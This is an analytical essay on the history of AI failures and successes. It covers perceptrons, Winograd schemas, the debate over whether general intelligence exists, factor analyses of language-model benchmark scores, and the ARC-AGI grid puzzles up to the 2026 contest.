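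Deep Blue also needed a person to move its pieces. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this paradox by arguing that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult only because we are bad at it.

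Lighthill had already written that engineers had found even the hand-eye coordination an octopus can learn formidably difficult. Minsky, in an interview that Olazaran quotes, described robots as "a sort of hobby" and said that studying the senses was not the best way to think about thinking. A clumsy robot arm can look like an engineering nuisance if intelligence is one general ability, but it is a major failure if seeing and grasping are old, elaborate abilities in their own right.

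Table tennis shows how long such a failure can last. Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a robot arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play. Papert answered that whether a particular arm could intercept a ball in flight was a routine engineering question, and that philosophy had nothing to add to it. Dreyfus was wrong about the speed of the arm. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a robot that won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners but, more than fifty years after Dreyfus's claim, still lost to all the advanced players.

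### Winograd schemas

Lighthill made one exception, for a program by Terry Winograd that could hold a conversation in ordinary English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. But he thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending the program to a much wider world. Winograd had also pointed out how much knowledge interpreting a single pronoun can require. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators.

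Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such pairs into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they set out in full in 2012. They wanted to replace conversation tests, which a program can pass by dodging questions and making jokes. They intended the new test to require both common-sense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Changing one word reverses the answer, so simple grammatical rules don't help, and the designers tried to choose sentences that nobody could settle by counting which words occur together on the web.

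For a few years the test did look hard for computers. In a 2016 contest the best entrant got 58% of the first-round questions right, short of the 90% it needed. In February 2019 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-2, a language model not trained specifically for the task. By November Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, a little below what people score. They had trained a model on tens of thousands of similar questions that they had collected for a new test, WinoGrande.

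Those who had treated failure on the schemas as a sign that machines lacked common sense now had to decide what success meant. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were relying on accidental patterns in the wording. They filtered WinoGrande to remove as many of these patterns as they could, and their best model then scored 79%, while people scored 94%. Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors later agreed that AI had defeated the challenge, but did not think that common-sense reasoning was solved. This resembles Hofstadter's retreat over chess, but improves on it because Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected a specific shortcut and showed that scores fell when they made it harder to use.

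### What made some failures last

Single-layer networks still cannot compute exclusive-or, just as they could not in 1969, because the limit follows from the arithmetic. Blind search still runs into the combinatorial explosion for the same kind of reason. Low scores have been much less permanent. Chess programs went from losing to a child to beating the world champion in 37 years, and programs went from poor to strong results on Winograd schemas in three.

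Whether a failure was shown by a proof or by test scores did not settle how much it mattered. Minsky and Papert's theorems applied to a particular architecture, and engineers avoided those limits by changing the architecture. Some people wrongly extended the result to all neural networks, a step no one had proved. Hand-written systems remained brittle for decades, although no theorem showed that they had to. Critics could explain that the problem kept returning because each repair covered only what someone had thought to write down, and the next patient or sentence would need something else.

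So a failure is more likely to last if someone can explain its cause and developers can't remove that cause without building a different kind of system. Even then, it may last only in the old kind. Dreyfus proposed a plausible cause but was still wrong, because he attributed a weakness of the programs people were writing at the time to all digital computers. Robots' clumsiness doesn't fit this rule well, since it lasted longer than most failures even though the evidence for it was only a record of poor performance.

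This is much easier to see in hindsight. In 1969 nobody could have known whether a method for training deeper networks was two years away or fifty. Marvin Denicoff, who funded such work at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say one more year and another million dollars would have been enough. Most never got the chance to prove it, and some were surely wrong.

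Six famous disputes are also a poor sample. Reversals make good stories, so people remember the critics who turned out to be wrong and forget the methods that failed for good and have no defenders left. A list of abandoned research programmes would make sceptics look better. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about AI's future depend more on views of how technology develops than on technical facts. If they are right, people who expect obstacles to be overcome will compare the next failure to perceptrons, while others will compare it to Cyc.

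## Whether test scores reveal one ability or many

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes enough from both men to reconstruct their arguments.

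LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. It seems general to us because we only notice problems that our minds can represent, a point LeCun had also made in a talk that Columbia Engineering describes. LeCun's example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because human memory is too small to keep track of the rapidly growing tree of possible moves when looking ahead.

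Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program. On chess, he was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented it at all.

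In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to Hassabis's argument from Turing machines. A cheap laptop with enough memory can also run any program, but that doesn't mean it could learn to do anything.

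The "tiny sliver" is less damaging than it sounds. There are 2^1024, or about 10^308, rules for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but almost all of them have no pattern to learn, as with the problems covered by the no-free-lunch theorems.

Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". Both sides accept that finite minds specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues also describe people as "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things". Hassabis would call that general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to talk about adaptability, which they would judge by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. LeCun and Hassabis also don't disagree much about whether AI has reached human level. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis thinks current systems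 are "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

The empirical question is how much getting better at one kind of problem helps a model with others, such as whether improving its mathematics also improves its legal reasoning and planning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, takes a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. According to The Decoder, he thinks that models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still can't learn from experience.

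### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues call the two ends of their spectrum intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. A realist holds that a single universal process constitutes intelligence, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist denies all three. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. A pluralist would say that this is not a better or worse version of how people navigate, because ants and people are solving different problems.

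Oldenburg and colleagues also give a table of signs by which to recognise each position. In shortened form, most of it looks like this:

| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | Rejects the comparison |
| Benchmarks | Combines scores across subjects | Separate scores with an overall ranking | Separate scores only |
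| Steady gains from larger models | Evidence of convergence on AGI | Progress, but with gaps | Better fit to particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems | Some of each | Fundamental mismatches |
| Preferred design | One general-purpose model | A modular system | Specialised models |
| Main risk | AGI | Both AGI and present harms | Present harms in particular settings |

LeCun's views fit several categories. Like a pluralist, he denies that human intelligence is general. But he also says intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which sounds like a single universal process, yet the system he wants to build is modular.

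In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's competence in many subjects as a sign that it was "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), Melanie Mitchell warned against treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, since the two may not lie on a continuum. She cited Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

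Oldenburg and colleagues present these as opposite interpretations of the same data, but Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out. Her warning also doesn't require pluralism. Someone could believe that intelligence is one universal process and still think progress with current methods doesn't lead to it. The two views are better evidence of disagreement about what counts as progress than about how many kinds of intelligence there are.

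The division into skill-stack, general-search and tool-extended views differs from Oldenburg and colleagues' division in three ways. Someone who thinks skills are separate can still compare two systems skill by skill, whereas a strict pluralist thinks such comparisons are meaningless. Someone who believes in a general ability to learn need not think there is one best algorithm for it. And the tool-extended view is about where an intelligent system ends, so it doesn't fit on a scale from one ability to many. Oldenburg and colleagues come closest to that question when they discuss octopuses, which do much of their neural processing in their arms.

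### One factor or several

Psychologists have a statistical method for studying a similar dispute about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among tests. Among people, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, which measures how much scores differ.

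Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models' test scores. The earliest of these studies, Burnell, Hao and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) each found a strong general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also found a strong general factor, but with reservations. The studies use somewhat different statistics, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

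| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% for one factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
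| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 | 79.4% for the first component |

Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. With only 29 language models, their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they acknowledge, and the factors were correlated with one another. But language models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain if models differ mainly in a single ability.

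Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. Part of the general factor's strength may come from their choice of tests. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and three measures of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. *ADELE technical blog* says studies find different numbers of factors partly because their test collections are too narrow for this kind of analysis. The number also depends on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu cites Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

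Tests in one subject may not share a strong common factor either. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the first component accounted for only 16.5% of the variance on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. This doesn't contradict the table, because scores on individual tasks are much noisier than scores on whole benchmarks, but it does show that a benchmark's average can hide much of the variation in performance on individual tasks.

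Zhu's own study examined whether four tests meant to resemble paid work measure something that academic tests miss. Factor analysis found no separate factor for these four. Zhu then hid each test in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With linear methods, which predicted best, three factors did somewhat better than one, both for the work tests and for the other eight. One factor did better with methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore seems to lose some information about a model, though the lost information doesn't divide neatly into academic and practical ability.

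Epoch AI found a hint of the same thing in a weak second component. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. Krakauer makes the stronger claim that the general factor has been weakening since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% to 64%. However, the lower figure is based on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

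The usual lists of separate human abilities don't predict models' scores very well. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology, grouped under headings such as working memory and social reasoning. The scores shared two dimensions, the first closely tied to model size. On average, a model's scores on other tasks in the same group improved predictions of its score on a task no more than its scores on a random group of tasks did. This is a problem for a skill-stack view that borrows its list of skills from human psychology, though models might have separate skills that divide up differently from ours.

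A strong general factor is also much weaker evidence of generality than the name suggests. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in dogs and deer, but this doesn't mean that those animals could learn anything computable. A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another. If every model scores zero on a test of remembering what a user said yesterday, that test has no effect on the correlations among the other tests, however serious the gap. A factor analysis of models' scores therefore can't settle whether LeCun or Hassabis is right about how general a mind is.

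### How separate elements can produce a general factor

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that merely summarises test scores from one that corresponds to a single capacity causing them. Spearman believed in such a capacity, but in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the statistics don't require one. In Thomson's model, the mind consists of many small independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them.

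Suppose there are 100 elements, which all vary equally from one test-taker to another, and the score on a test is the sum of 60 of them. Another test draws its own 60 at random. Each element in the first test has a 60% chance of being in the other one too, so the tests share about 36 elements. Their expected correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of either test:

36 / 60 = 0.6

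More generally, if two tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the elements, their expected correlation is about √(*pq*).

Suppose there are 12 such tests. If every pair correlates at 0.6, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.6) / 12, or 63%, of the variance, which is close to Ilić and Gignac's result. The chance that any one element is in all 12 tests is 0.6^12, or about 0.2%, so with 100 elements, there is usually none that every test uses. A researcher who saw only the scores might well conclude that one ability lay behind them.

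In a language model, an element might be something like the mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for both addition and journal citations. Many such mechanisms, each useful in only some tasks, could make scores rise together without any central reasoning ability.

Even under Thomson's model, the correlations count against the strictest version of the skill-stack view. If each test drew on only 10 of the 100 elements, the expected correlation would be 0.1. To get the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to use about 73. So if shared elements explain the correlations, a history test and a mathematics test must use mostly the same ones. Someone who holds the general-search view could fairly ask how a large set of elements that nearly every task uses differs from a general ability. The difference is that developers could improve some of the elements without improving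 the others.

### Size, release date and training data

Thomson assumed that the elements vary independently. In language models they probably don't, because a larger model may be better at everything. For example, a developer might train a small, a medium and a large model on the same text, and each might learn law from legal documents and arithmetic from worked sums. If the larger models have room to learn both subjects better, their law and arithmetic scores will rise together, even if the two skills use entirely separate parts of the network.

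Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tend to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and also found a general factor that rose steadily with size, alongside factors specific to each benchmark. They warn that many entries are slightly modified copies of a few base models, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem by cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591.

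Release dates have a similar effect, because newer models usually have better training as well as more of it. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between tests. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points before running the analysis, and reported the drop of 14.9 as a failed prediction.

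Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. According to Zhu's summary, this reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the common pattern remained in all three studies.

It is hard to say what the surviving part consists of. Some of it may reflect the quality or amount of training, which size and date only partly capture. The adjustment may also remove too much. If larger models score higher because they have more of a general ability, then adjusting for size removes part of that ability from the scores.

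Shared training data could also produce the correlations. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This overlap could not explain why some models score higher than others if they all learned equally well from exactly the same text, but developers collect different amounts. A developer who collects more of the web gets more law, arithmetic and programming at once, so models that have seen more of one subject have usually seen more of the others.

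Developers may also bundle abilities on purpose. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even in the deep world if training on it also improved performance on other tasks.

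### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This would help, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Even if the scores did correlate, the cause could be model size.

Researchers could avoid both problems by training the models themselves. They might train 60 models in three sizes, all on the same total amount of text. At each size, a quarter of the models would get an ordinary mixture of text, a quarter extra mathematics, a quarter extra law, and a quarter extra of both. Each combination of size and mixture would have five models with different random starting points, to show how much scores vary by chance. Commercial developers usually change model size and the amounts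 of mathematics and law together. In this design, extra law would be equally common in large and small models, and in models with and without extra mathematics.

The researchers would then test every model on mathematics, law and some tasks invented after training, such as working out the grammar of a made-up language from examples. The explanations predict different results:

| If the correlations come from | Then one would expect |
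|---|---|
| One general ability | Extra mathematics that improves the mathematics score also improves law and the made-up language |
| Overlapping elements | Extra mathematics improves only tasks that use some of the same mechanisms, and disabling those mechanisms removes the improvement |
| Model size | Scores on different subjects rise together across sizes but are nearly unrelated among models of the same size and mixture |
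| Bundled training data | Mathematics and law scores are nearly unrelated once the amounts of text on each vary independently |

More than one explanation could be partly right, and the experiment could estimate how much each contributes. If extra mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 20 points, law by 2 and the made-up language by 1, the general ability would exist but be of little practical use to a developer. Gains of 20, 12 and 10 would be much harder to explain by separate skills alone.

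The main weakness is cost, because a university laboratory could afford to train sixty small models but not sixty of the size that leading companies train. Small models might also transfer less of what they learn from one subject to another than large ones do. In that case a negative result would be weak evidence about the models that LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about, but LeCun would find a clear positive result hard to dismiss.

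## What failing and then passing the ARC grid puzzles showed

A model may score well in law only because its developers trained it on a lot of legal text. In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that, in principle, nobody could prepare for. The puzzles consist of small coloured grids, and each has its own rule. AI systems did badly on them for about five years. By the end of 2026 the best systems had almost perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Several researchers had published explanations of the failure before AI systems succeeded, so one can compare those explanations with the later results.

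### A puzzle in miniature

This invented puzzle uses the same format as the real ones. In the grids, 0 is black, 2 is red and 3 is green.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     3 3 3 0       3 0 0 0       3 0 0 3
          0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0       3 0 0 0
          3 0 0 0       0 3 3 0       3 3 0 0

Output    2 2 2 0       3 0 0 0       ?
          0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          3 0 0 0       0 2 2 0
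```

In both examples, the largest shape turns red, so in the test grid the four-cell L should turn red and the single cell should stay green. The first example alone would also fit the rule that the top shape turns red, but in the second example the bottom shape turns red.

Real grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A puzzle typically comes with three examples, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each test grid. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, the idea of one shape enclosing another, and simple arithmetic.

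A public set of training puzzles introduces these concepts, but official scores come from hidden puzzles with different rules. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. One is fully private, and the other is "semi-private" because the organisers have to send its puzzles to companies' models over the internet, where they might leak. The design is meant to keep built-in knowledge and practice small, since these are the two quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula for intelligence.

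### What people score

Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, argues that they were probably not typical. It cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Yet for 99% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten workers who tried the puzzle solved it.

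These figures are compatible. If ten people each had an independent 64% chance of solving a puzzle, all ten would fail only about four times in 100,000. A panel of ordinary solvers can therefore score close to 100% if a puzzle counts as solved when any one of them solves it.

For ARC-AGI-2 the organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts each. This is stricter, but a puzzle that most people fail can still easily qualify. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a 40% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 93% of the time. The human panel's score of 100% is therefore partly a result of how the organisers selected the puzzles. A machine can beat the average person long before it matches the panel, and announcements about "human-level" scores often don't make clear whether the comparison is with the average person or the panel.

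### Five years of failure, then o3

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles. It was written by a contestant known as icecuber and used brute-force search, trying combinations of ready-made grid operations, such as cropping and recolouring, until one reproduced the examples. Other entrants searched in similar ways but solved different puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reported that the teams had solved 49% of the puzzles between them. The organisers concluded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 carried little information about general intelligence. They wrote this before any AI system had passed the test, which makes the conclusion more credible than it would have been afterwards.

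LLMs did poorly on the puzzles at first. In 2024 GPT-4o got 5% of the semi-private puzzles right when asked for the answer directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had the same model write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. That raised the score to 43%.

During the five-month 2024 contest, the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team that achieved it, used test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering. MindsAI did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Other entrants combined networks that directly predict the output grid with networks that write a program, because the two kinds tended to solve different puzzles.

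Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. On 6 December 2024, ARC Prize's organisers called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Two weeks later, they announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

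The organisers' statement was partly right, because contest entries had to run offline on modest hardware, which o3 could not have done. But o3 was a serious counterexample for anyone who had taken five years of low scores as a sign that LLMs could not adapt to new problems. Chollet accepted this and said o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model and scored only 53% at its medium setting.

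### The second version

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same format but more complex rules. ARC Prize (2025) gives the scores and costs for that year, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the commercial models of 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results that the organisers released on 4 December 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle, or limit |
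|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | None given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | None given |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | Contest hardware, offline |

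Three other teams also passed the 85% target in the 2026 contest. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top score even if no one reached the target, because this was the test's last year in the contest. Chen's win alone would therefore have proved little, but Chen's score was well above the target.

Doing well on ARC-AGI-1 did not guarantee doing well on ARC-AGI-2. Beam 1.0, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, scored 74% on the first and 23.5% on the second. The gap had almost closed for the strongest models. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as several models from Google and Anthropic, so that test can no longer distinguish among them.

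### Guess, test, revise

Many successful systems generate a candidate rule, test it on the examples and revise it if it fails, a loop that Newell and Simon would have recognised. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a simple system of this kind. It uses some model calls to explore the examples and summarise the findings, and others to turn those summaries into a description of the rule and a Python function that carries it out. The harness runs each function on the examples and ranks the functions by how many outputs they reproduce exactly. If two differently written functions give the same test grid, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then submits the best candidates.

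In the miniature puzzle, a function that recolours the top shape would get one of the two examples right. A function that recolours the largest shape would get both right, and so would one that recolours the widest shape. Because these last two functions also produce the same test grid, the harness would treat them as a single candidate.

Revising a rule is harder than testing it. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) points out that first guesses often involve the wrong objects, spatial relation or condition, and a wrong output gives little indication of which part of the rule to change.

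Chollet and colleagues call the cycle a refinement loop, and they do not think it requires Python. One entrant, Jeremy Berman, evolved rules written in ordinary English. In test-time training, the program being revised is the network's own weights. Reasoning models also revise their answers as they write. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution might not meet all the constraints, then tried other arrangements. But more revision isn't always useful. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

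Program search may be too broad a category. If rewriting code, adjusting weights and thinking in words all count as program search, almost any success would support the claim that program search is what matters. Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim had the same problem when they counted reasoning strategies as knowledge.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

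Much of Frieder's work went into making the system run within 12 hours on four graphics processors. The model has 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed some of its specialised subnetworks, stored much of the rest at three bits per number, and retrained it to recover accuracy lost in the compression. To speed up the writing, a small helper model drafts text for the large one to check. One submission also used weights that Frieder had improved with reinforcement learning. If a run covers both hidden sets, the system has about 12 minutes of one processor's time per puzzle.

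Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices, not from any single component. This sounds like Minsky's remark that there is no trick, but the parts do very different jobs. Compression and faster text generation aren't specific to puzzles and would help with almost any task. A single loop around one model still finds the rules, and both are general.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that they thought engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85% accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently would need "fundamental science and new ideas". Later that year, four teams reached 85% within the contest's limits, and Frieder came close to their scores with what looks mostly like good engineering. Chollet and colleagues may still be right about learning efficiently from little data, because Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

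### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on about 300 of the public training puzzles, or 75% of them. The rules allowed this, since the organisers published those puzzles to teach the basic concepts. But the human testers had not studied hundreds of puzzles first. When the result came out, ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had contributed to the score. NVARC, the 2025 winner, also trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

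A model that can't memorise the answers to private puzzles can still become familiar with the kind of puzzle. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It thought this exposure was helping models solve the hidden puzzles, but could not say how much, or whether developers had exposed them to the data deliberately.

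Changing the format would help show how much of the success depends on familiarity with it. Testers could shuffle which digit stands for which colour, or replace the square cells with hexagons. If scores hardly changed, that familiarity could not explain much of the success, although familiarity with common kinds of rule still might.

Very small systems also hint at what is possible without such practice. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's AlexNot, the search program without a neural network, did better on ARC-AGI-2, but its designers had chosen its basic notions with ARC in mind.

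In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on many ARC puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It may have done better than the network that scored 20% partly because it saw other puzzles, though the two networks differ in many other ways too.

Faisal reports that in December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two scores come from different hidden sets. "From scratch" means only that the model did not start from one already trained on other data, so it may still have been trained on a great many puzzles. Even so, a model can solve a third of ARC-AGI-2 without being trained on most of the internet. Solving nine-tenths may require that kind of training,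 since Frieder's system depended on a large language model.

### Right answers from the wrong concept

A system can also get the right answer with the wrong rule. In the miniature puzzle, "the widest shape turns red" gives the correct test grid. That rule would fail on a new grid with a column of three green cells and a separate row of two, because the column is larger but the row is wider.

Melanie Mitchell's group had designed a test for this before any model did well on ARC. ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, has 16 groups of fairly simple puzzles, and each group contains variations on a single concept, such as inside and outside. A person or model that has the concept should solve most puzzles in the group, while one relying on a shortcut should solve only those where the shortcut works.

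In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave these puzzles to o3 and other models and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. Given the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did. Many of the models' rules relied on surface features of the grids.

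When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy dropped sharply. A substantial share of their rules were still right, but the models often failed to apply them. Scores alone would therefore have overstated the models' abilities with text and understated them with images.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, and these models are much weaker than those that passed ARC-AGI-2 a year later. Systems that write programs are easier to check, because anyone can run the program on new grids and see where it fails. If the winning programs of 2026 also failed on small variations of the puzzles they had solved, that would be a good reason to discount their scores.

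### How each view explains the failure and the success

The general-search view was the one stated most clearly in advance. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem approachable by any existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning. He added that a human-level solver would let people program an AI, from a handful of demonstrations, to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. On this view, the early failures showed that LLMs lacked a general ability to adapt, and the later success should show that they have acquired some of it.

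ARC Prize accepted part of this conclusion in 2025, with two qualifications. One was that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*), not just solving them. Efficiency was already central to Chollet's 2019 definition, so this was not a new requirement.

The other qualification, that models' reasoning depends on their knowledge, is harder to reconcile with the puzzles' design, because Chollet meant them to require almost no knowledge. If knowledge explains the models' success, it is presumably knowledge of ARC-like puzzles, which would mean the test did not prevent practice from helping as well as he had hoped.

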